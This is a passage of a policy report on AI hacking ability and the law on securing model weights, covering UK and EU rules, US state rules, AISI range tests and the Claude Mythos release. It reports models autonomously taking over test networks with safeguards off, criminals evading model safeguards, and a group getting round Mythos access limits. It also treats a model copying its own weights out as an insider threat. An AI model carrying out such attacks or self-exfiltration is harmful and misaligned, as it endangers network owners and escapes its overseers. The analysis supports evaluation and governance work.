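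### Two forecasts

NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked ahead to 2025, on 24 January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. Both draw on classified intelligence as well as public material and use the British intelligence community's standard terms for probability. "Almost certain" means a chance of at least 95 per cent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "unlikely" 25 to 35, and "remote chance" 5 or less.

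In the first assessment, the NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. It expected attackers' gains to be uneven and graded them by task and type of attacker. The four grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Task | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers, opportunists, activists |
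|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving between machines inside a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

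The least skilled attackers stood to gain most, mainly because a chatbot can write a convincing email without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. They may still be far weaker than state teams, even if those teams improve less. The NCSC judged that the most capable states were almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced operations. Using AI to create malware that evades security filters, for instance, would require a model trained on good exploit data, and there was a realistic possibility that such states had enough of it. Finding new flaws and moving through networks would continue to depend on human experts. These judgements assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period.

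By May 2025 the NCSC's emphasis had moved from deception to software flaws. It thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI help in finding flaws and writing exploits. Skilled groups able to adapt a model, or build their own, would highly likely get better at discovering zero-days. Other attackers would use AI against known flaws in unpatched systems. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

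The NCSC still expected only the most capable states to benefit fully from AI in advanced operations. It judged that most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models, and that skilled criminals were highly likely to get around the safeguards on available models and sell the result as a service to less skilled ones.

Two judgements in the NCSC's 2025 assessment are especially useful for checking it later. The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", because skilled people would have to stay involved. It also judged that "technical surprise is likely", which means a better than even chance on the standard scale.

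### Tests up to spring 2026

AISI has tested AI hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and then by setting short challenges in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which can require ten years' experience, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

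The institute also estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before models can no longer complete it alone. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The difference matters over a year, in which the length would grow by a factor of:

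at eight months: 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

at 4.7 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. The institute could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later used to test GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus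 4.6.

AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. There were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery. About a month later, in May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

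### The hardened network

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the builders did not leave a weak route for the model to find, so it had to discover its own.

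AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
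| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The figures that led the news coverage, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Twelve successes in a row also don't mean that the model never fails. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score:

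0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

Both models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once detected. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

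The institute also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that they can take over a hardened network from inside than that they can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

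AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results are a fair guide to what a thief could do with the weights, but they do not reflect public use.

If running a stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about as much as AISI's tests, even the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker would cover five attempts on a network like Zero Energy. An amateur is unlikely to have the weights or the hardware, but a thief who passed the weights to a criminal group with rented servers would greatly increase the number of people able to attack hardened targets. AISI's tests are the strongest public evidence so far for the first premise of the case for guarding weights, that the model makes an attacker much more powerful.

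### How the forecasts held up

The NCSC was right that software flaws would matter most. By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave these figures when he launched its annual report.

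The predicted increase in attacks took longer to appear. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. These findings are compatible if attackers were using AI mainly on old weaknesses and not yet on the many newly discovered ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported an NCSC description that fits this reading: none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise have lacked. This matches the NCSC's 2025 prediction that AI would improve existing methods of attack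 and not create new kinds.

The forecast on fully automated attacks has held up least well. Nineteen months after the NCSC called them unlikely by 2027, two models carried out an original attack on a hardened network from start to finish without human help. This single result does not prove that the estimate was bad, since an event with a 30 per cent chance happens nearly one time in three. The NCSC was also forecasting real attacks, in which defenders respond, and AISI's range had no defenders. The forecast could still turn out to be right about what attackers will do by 2027, but it is out of date as a guide to what models can do.

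Events outside the laboratory support a similar judgement. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, but most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

The 2024 table became outdated even faster, particularly its row on moving between machines. There the NCSC expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help and novices none, but no model could have finished The Last Ones without being able to move between machines. The table only covered the period to 2025, though, and included a warning that a breakthrough would change the forecast. The NCSC has since published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028.

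### What the assessments imply for weights

Neither of the first two assessments mentions model weights, so neither connects AI hacking ability to protecting them. The 2024 assessment expressly excludes threats to AI tools themselves.

In 2025 the NCSC came closer to citing AI hacking ability as a reason to protect model weights. It judged that "insufficient cyber security" would almost certainly give state-linked attackers and criminals more opportunity to misuse AI systems for attacks, and warned that developers racing to release a product might neglect security. That is a reason to protect AI systems based on what attackers could do with them. The NCSC's definition of an AI system includes models, so the warning weakly implies that weights need protection too. But its examples of poor security are weak encryption of data in transit, poor management of passwords and accounts, and the collection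 of too much information about users. The assessment also describes attackers who use a flaw in an AI system to reach the rest of a company's network, which would be dangerous even if the model could not hack.

The NCSC's reasoning supports guarding model weights, although the NCSC does not make that argument itself. In both assessments, advanced AI hacking is limited to a few states because it requires investment, expertise and good training data. A frontier model's weights are the product of all three. A less capable state that stole them would still need computing power and some skill, but it could avoid most of the obstacles the NCSC expected to hold it back. The forecast that only the most capable states would benefit fully therefore depends on nobody stealing a model that is already good at hacking.

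There is also a counterargument based on the tools attackers use. The NCSC attributed the rise in late 2026 largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. Better protection for OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights would not have prevented any of this, because open models can be downloaded without theft and resellers sell access to a model without holding its weights. The 2025 assessment had predicted that most groups would get access to AI in these ways.

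I think both arguments are right, but about different models. In the attacks of autumn 2026, hackers used abilities that are already easy to get, which do not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to take over a hardened network. If open models stay four to seven months behind, the lag AISI measured in July, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. Until then, keeping the weights secret and the safeguards on denies that ability to most attackers.

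Those months are useful because many organisations are slow to improve their defences. In 2025 the NCSC judged that a large proportion of systems would almost certainly fall behind the threat, and that there was only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027.

### Advice to ordinary organisations

British agencies direct most of their advice to possible victims of AI hacking. After the Mythos test in April 2026, AISI recommended regular updates, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logs, and pointed to a government scheme that helps organisations with basic security. It made no recommendations to the developers of such models. The June 2026 statement that the NCSC signed with its Five Eyes partners was similar.

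According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the NCSC warned in November that Britain should prepare for such an attack within that time and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. China is also the country American officials most often name as a likely thief of AI technology. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the press release for the annual report, calls for urgent investment in resilience after years in which organisations relied on "tech on the cheap".

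The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install urgent fixes within hours. RAND's lowest security level, by comparison, allows two weeks for updates.

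Like the June statement, this advice suits its readers, who have no frontier weights to protect. The NCSC has no power over developers in California, but it can address them, as it did in the 2023 guidelines, which it wrote with help from several of the largest. A warning about a "step change" in hacking ability would have been a natural occasion to ask them to protect the models behind it better.

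Faster patching does not help when the maker of old equipment no longer issues fixes. The owners would have to replace or disconnect it, which can take years. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said in his June 2026 speech that attackers would probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

### The Code of Practice and the ETSI standards

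Britain's main guidance for AI developers is the voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice of January 2025, which the NCSC produced with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It sets out 13 principles covering the life of an AI system from design to disposal, and specifies who should act on each, most often the developer that creates or adapts a model or the operator that puts it into service.

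The Code mentions weights directly in its principle on protecting assets. Developers are to put proportionate protections in place where weights or training data could be confidential. This leaves developers to decide which assets are confidential and which protections are proportionate. The Code has no equivalent of RAND's security levels, so a laboratory could take "proportionate" to mean either encrypted storage with a short list of authorised staff or a network with no outside connections.

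Other principles would protect weights without singling them out. Developers should keep an inventory of their assets, control access to models and training systems, and do development work in separate environments where staff have only the access they need. They should limit how fast outsiders can query a model, and test security before release, preferably with independent testers. Developers that retire a model or transfer it to someone else should dispose of their own copies securely.

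The Code is about threats to AI systems, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions that hijack a model. It does not give a model's hacking ability as a reason to protect its weights. A sensible developer would consider that ability when deciding what is proportionate, but a company that considered only its commercial losses would also be following the Code.

The government intended the Code to become the basis of a global standard through ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both keep the Code's principles and its wording on weights, but put them in a form that buyers can use in contracts. A bank could require an AI supplier to conform, and the supplier would then owe the bank a legal duty that it does not owe to the government. This would help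 most with ordinary suppliers, because a frontier laboratory with thousands of customers is less likely to change how it stores its weights for one customer.

The Code and the standards clearly pass only one of the five tests for a concrete demand, the one on the asset. They ask developers to analyse threats but do not specify which thieves the protection must withstand. They describe measures without saying how strong these must be, recommend testing without requiring that any official receive the results, and set no penalty for falling short.

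### Ministers in 2026

British ministers have talked about frontier AI mainly in terms of access and control. In Sydney in August, they and their Five Eyes counterparts sought timely access to frontier models for cyber security, in a communiqué that does not mention model weights.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the most prominent statement on 30 November, the day before AISI published the Zero Energy result. In a text the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact, which is planned to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

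The four subjects do not include securing weights, but two of them could cover it. A duty to disclose incidents might require a developer to report a theft of weights, and independent checks could extend to how a company protects its models. Both depend on negotiations that have barely begun. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so the Code's request for proportionate protections remains voluntary for now.

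## 2025–2026: state and European rules on securing weights

While American federal policy and British guidance remain voluntary, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to address the security of their weights. The two state laws require a company to publish a security plan and follow it. The EU law requires adequate protection, and a code of practice describes what that involves.

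### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Newsom had vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

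California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not define "unreleased", but the term most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of a closed model already on sale.

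A developer with less revenue must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it is not required to have a plan. This law therefore does not require it to secure its weights, however well its model can hack.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers some forms of hacking. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The word "storage" matters because if a company kept its weights on a poorly protected server and a thief let the stolen model attack a power grid on its own, the company's storage of the model would have contributed to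 the damage.

The law implies, but does not state, that hacking ability is the reason for securing weights. The link is closer than in Biden's 2023 order because the security measures are part of a plan for managing a risk that includes cyberattack.

The definition would not cover a criminal group that used a stolen model to write its attack programs but directed each step itself, even if the damage reached $3 billion. For biological and other weapons, though, expert-level help to a person is enough to meet the definition. This omission matters less now than when Newsom signed the law, because AISI has tested models that attack a hardened network from start to finish on their own.

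The rule on reporting thefts is weaker than the rule on planning. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about unauthorised access to weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", or if the harm amounts to a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best hacking model, the company would not have to report the theft unless it had already caused such harm. The law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also covers thefts leading to property damage, but that section does not set the reporting duty.

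No official inspects a company's defences. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. The state's Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, therefore depends largely on incident reports and on employees who notice that the company has broken its promises.

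### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the original and amended versions of the law. The original required developers to undergo a yearly independent audit and describe their cybersecurity measures. It also banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the audit and the ban and cut the penalties by 90%.

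The original also dealt with theft more directly. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it would have required developers to report unauthorised disclosure of weights within 72 hours if the disclosure increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to a "critical safety incident", a term taken from California's law. If the term has the same meaning in both states, developers must report a theft only if it has injured someone.

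New York's law now matches California's in most other respects. Cooley found that the amendments adopted California's required contents for the plan and its definition of catastrophic risk, so the two laws treat weights and cyberattacks the same way. New York gives its regulator more power, however. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises cybersecurity at other companies, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could use that power to ask for more about weights, although the law does not require it to.

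Neither version covers everyone who holds a copy. Companies that only host or use another developer's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A cloud company hosting a closed model would have duties only under its contract with the developer.

### The European law and its code

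The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 requires providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for these models and their physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate".

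*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety and security chapter, which came out on 10 July 2025. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

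The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list.

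Signatories must always assess four risks, including "cyber offence". This risk covers large, sophisticated attacks that a model makes possible, including by lowering the barriers for malicious people or automating the discovery of flaws. An attack counts whether or not a person directs it, so one by the gang that falls outside California's definition would be covered here.

The security commitment aims to keep systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Cyber offence is by definition one of those risks, so a signatory has to consider what a thief could do with its model as a hacking tool. This requirement is only implied, because a reader must combine the commitment with the list of risks, but a signatory cannot avoid it by deciding that hacking is not a concern.

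A model is exempt from the commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. As with the similar exemption in the withdrawn American export rule, it is unclear whether a closed model that is weaker overall but better at hacking would be exempt.

### The security goal

Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The company chooses the goal, but it must at least cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which the code defines as groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no existing access to the company. This definition almost exactly matches the criminal syndicate that RAND's SL3 should stop.

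The goal must also include "other expected threat actors". The code does not mention foreign states here, and it sets no level of protection against them. Governments have warned about foreign theft so often that a developer of a leading hacking model would struggle to deny that it expects state attackers, but it would decide for itself how strong a state attack its defences should withstand.

The definition of an insider is unusually wide, covering senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who get hired, people who leak by accident, and AI models. A model that copied its own weights out of the company would therefore be an insider threat. Hacking ability thus matters to security in two ways, because a model good at breaking into networks is more useful to a thief and harder to contain.

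The code lists measures against each danger:

- **Copies.** The company keeps a register of every device that stores weights, and receives an alert if anyone copies them to a device it does not manage.
- **Encryption.** Weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip. The company decrypts them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
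- **Access.** The company approves each person and program that can reach the weights and reviews the list at least every six months. It limits how many people have direct access, and uses methods such as caps on outgoing data.
- **Insiders.** Staff who could reach the weights undergo background checks, and the company periodically tests their integrity. Models run in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments that restrict what a program can touch.
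- **Testing.** The company stages mock attacks and hires outside reviewers if its own expertise is inadequate.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Several measures also lack numerical limits. RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to make full copies, whereas a signatory could give 300 people direct access and still argue that it had limited access as required. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, filled part of this gap with a sample plan for developers that sets SL3 as the minimum level of defence.

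| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must secure weights | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market |
| What they must do | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it | Provide adequate protection; signatories follow the code |
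| Who sees the details | The public, except for redacted parts | The public, except for redacted parts | The AI Office, in nearly all cases without redactions |
| When to report a theft | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, if it is a critical safety incident | Within five days, under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

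### One hacking model, three sets of rules

A hypothetical American company has annual revenue of €10 billion. Its closed model, trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, can take over a hardened network by itself, and no open model comes close. The company has signed the European code and plans to sell access to the model in California, New York and the EU from Monday 1 March 2027.

California would require the developer to have a published plan explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects weights. By the release date, the developer would also have to publish a summary of its assessment of the model's catastrophic risks, but it would not need anyone's approval to release the model. It would already be sending the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

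New York would require much the same documents, and the company would send the summaries to the new office. It would also have to file a statement naming its owners and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs before it could develop, deploy or operate the model in the state.

The European work would take much longer. The company would have to test the model's hacking ability with methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse it, and would normally have to bring in independent evaluators. Its Security Goal would have to name the attackers it meant to keep out, and it would have to put the measures against them in place. It would have to confirm its risk plan by 15 February and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, by 22 February. A full report on the model, including its security, would be due on release, but the company could delay it until 22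 March if the AI Office considered the company to be acting in good faith and received an interim report.

Under the code, a company that judged the risk from theft unacceptable also could not release the model until it had improved its defences. The company would make that judgement itself, but the AI Office would see its reasoning. The protection would have to cover the weights wherever they were stored, including on a server in California, which the American export rule would not have covered.

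The state laws provide better coverage than the EU rules for models that are never sold. If the company kept an even stronger model for its own research, its California plan would have to cover those weights too. The EU duties depend on a model being placed on the European market, so they might not cover one that stayed in the laboratory.

### Keeping a promise or meeting a standard

If the company lets 400 researchers copy the weights and accurately discloses this in its California plan, the Attorney General would struggle to show a violation. A competitor that promised to limit copying to 20 people but allowed 25 would have broken the law, even though its weights were much safer. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their own plans, a cautious lawyer might respond by promising less. The company could also weaken its plan later, provided it published the new version and its reasons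 within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) therefore argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. The incentive problem Nevo described supports this argument, since a plan that suits a company's shareholders will usually fall short of one that suits everyone else.

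The size of the penalties matters as well. If the company skipped a promised security upgrade that cost €100 million, California could fine it $1 million for that violation. The most that the Commission could fine it is:

0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

Even with a one in three chance of being caught, the expected fine at that maximum would equal the cost of the upgrade. In California, deterrence would probably have to come mostly from the damage to the company's reputation.

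The case for disclosure is that officials do not yet know enough to set good standards. RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about how to stop states, so a legislature that chose between their views in 2025 might have chosen badly. California's legislators wrote in the law that large developers had adopted such plans voluntarily but reported inconsistently. Requiring publication lets outsiders compare companies, gives employees a written promise to hold their employer to, and produces evidence that could support a later standard. It also spares small companies the cost of measures designed for large ones.

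Public disclosure reveals less about weight security, however, because a company may redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity. It should do so, since thieves can read a published plan. The public may therefore learn that a company limits access to its weights without learning how. The European arrangement avoids this problem by having companies send the details to a regulator in confidence. That makes it a better model for security, even if publication works well for other risks.

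The code partly avoids outdated rules by setting fixed objectives and letting companies find better ways to meet them. Its drafters also asked the Commission to review it about every two years and to allow emergency updates. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, since a regulator that receives detailed security reports needs people who can judge whether the defences are good.

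### Enforcement and the federal challenge

The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Commission's powers, which include demanding information, accessing models and ordering recalls. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

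Neither the Commission nor California's Attorney General appears to have announced a penalty over weight security in 2026. This is little evidence of how well companies complied, because the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December, and California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. The state's first anonymised report on incidents is due from January 2027.

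The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override them. Pozza, Scott and White described the RAISE Act as in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal law. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, so both state laws stand. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

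A federal law could protect weights better than the states do if it replaced the state plans with a security standard. If it merely cancelled the plans, a developer that sells only to American businesses and consumers would have no general duty to secure its weights. Companies that also sell in Europe would still have to satisfy the AI Office.

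## Mid-2026: Claude Mythos and two presidential directives

In April 2026, while the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Within two months, President Trump had signed two directives on advanced AI. The first, an executive order, covers models based on their hacking ability. The second, NSPM-11, offers AI companies help against foreign copying. Neither directive sets a standard for protecting model weights.

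### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. A flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

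Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. This fits Moonshot's later finding that removing attack material from training only slightly reduced a model's gain in hacking ability.

Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before less careful people got similar models, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. It offered free use worth up to $100 million and did not plan a general release.

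Hacking ability was therefore an explicit reason for restricting access to the model. Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes of the details of flaws that software makers had not yet fixed, so that it could later prove what it had known without helping attackers. The announcement does not mention weights, but the plan depended on keeping them secret, because a thief could have used the model to look for the same flaws.

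By one measure, the defenders' head start lasted at least three months. In July, the open model Kimi K3 did not get as far through the British institute's simulated network attack as Mythos Preview had in April.

Some people in the industry suspected exaggeration, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". But the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him. The British tests support his view, at least for attacks on weakly defended networks.

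Anthropic widened access in October by introducing three tiers for security professionals who pass its checks. The tiers offer fewer automatic blocks on requests and access to newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Access through a contractor

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got around the restriction on the day the model was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the training-data company Mercor. The group still had access two weeks later but reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

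This was unauthorised use of a model, not weight theft. The group sent requests to a copy that Anthropic or its supplier controlled, so the company could still cut off their access. Better protection of the weights might not have stopped them, since they apparently never needed access to the weights file.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. An invented example shows why numbers matter so much. If 2,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance of at least one leak would be:

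1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 0.86

Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could breach the model, China must already have done so. He offered no evidence, and such a breach might likewise have given China access through an account rather than a copy of the model.

### How officials reacted

In early May, the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, and what the president signed in June is close to that.

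That was a change for an administration that had celebrated the end of Biden's reporting rules. The timing and press accounts suggest that Mythos Preview was a large part of the reason. But the options under discussion concerned who would examine a model and when, not how its developer should store the weights.

Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the most alarming account of the model's abilities. At a banking committee hearing on 11 June, he argued for mandatory testing before release and said that Mythos had taken hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

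Warner was repeating what he said Rudd had told him, and neither the NSA nor Anthropic would comment. An official confirmed that testing had taken place through Project Glasswing, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle broadcaster. When social media posts turned Warner's remark into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA, the Economist writer who had quoted him corrected them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* describes the test as an authorised internal exercise in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces the false story to the quotation being taken out of context.

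The evidence that a test took place is therefore fairly good, but the only source for its result is one secondhand sentence. That sentence does not establish how many systems the testers tried, what access they started with, or how much people and other tools contributed.

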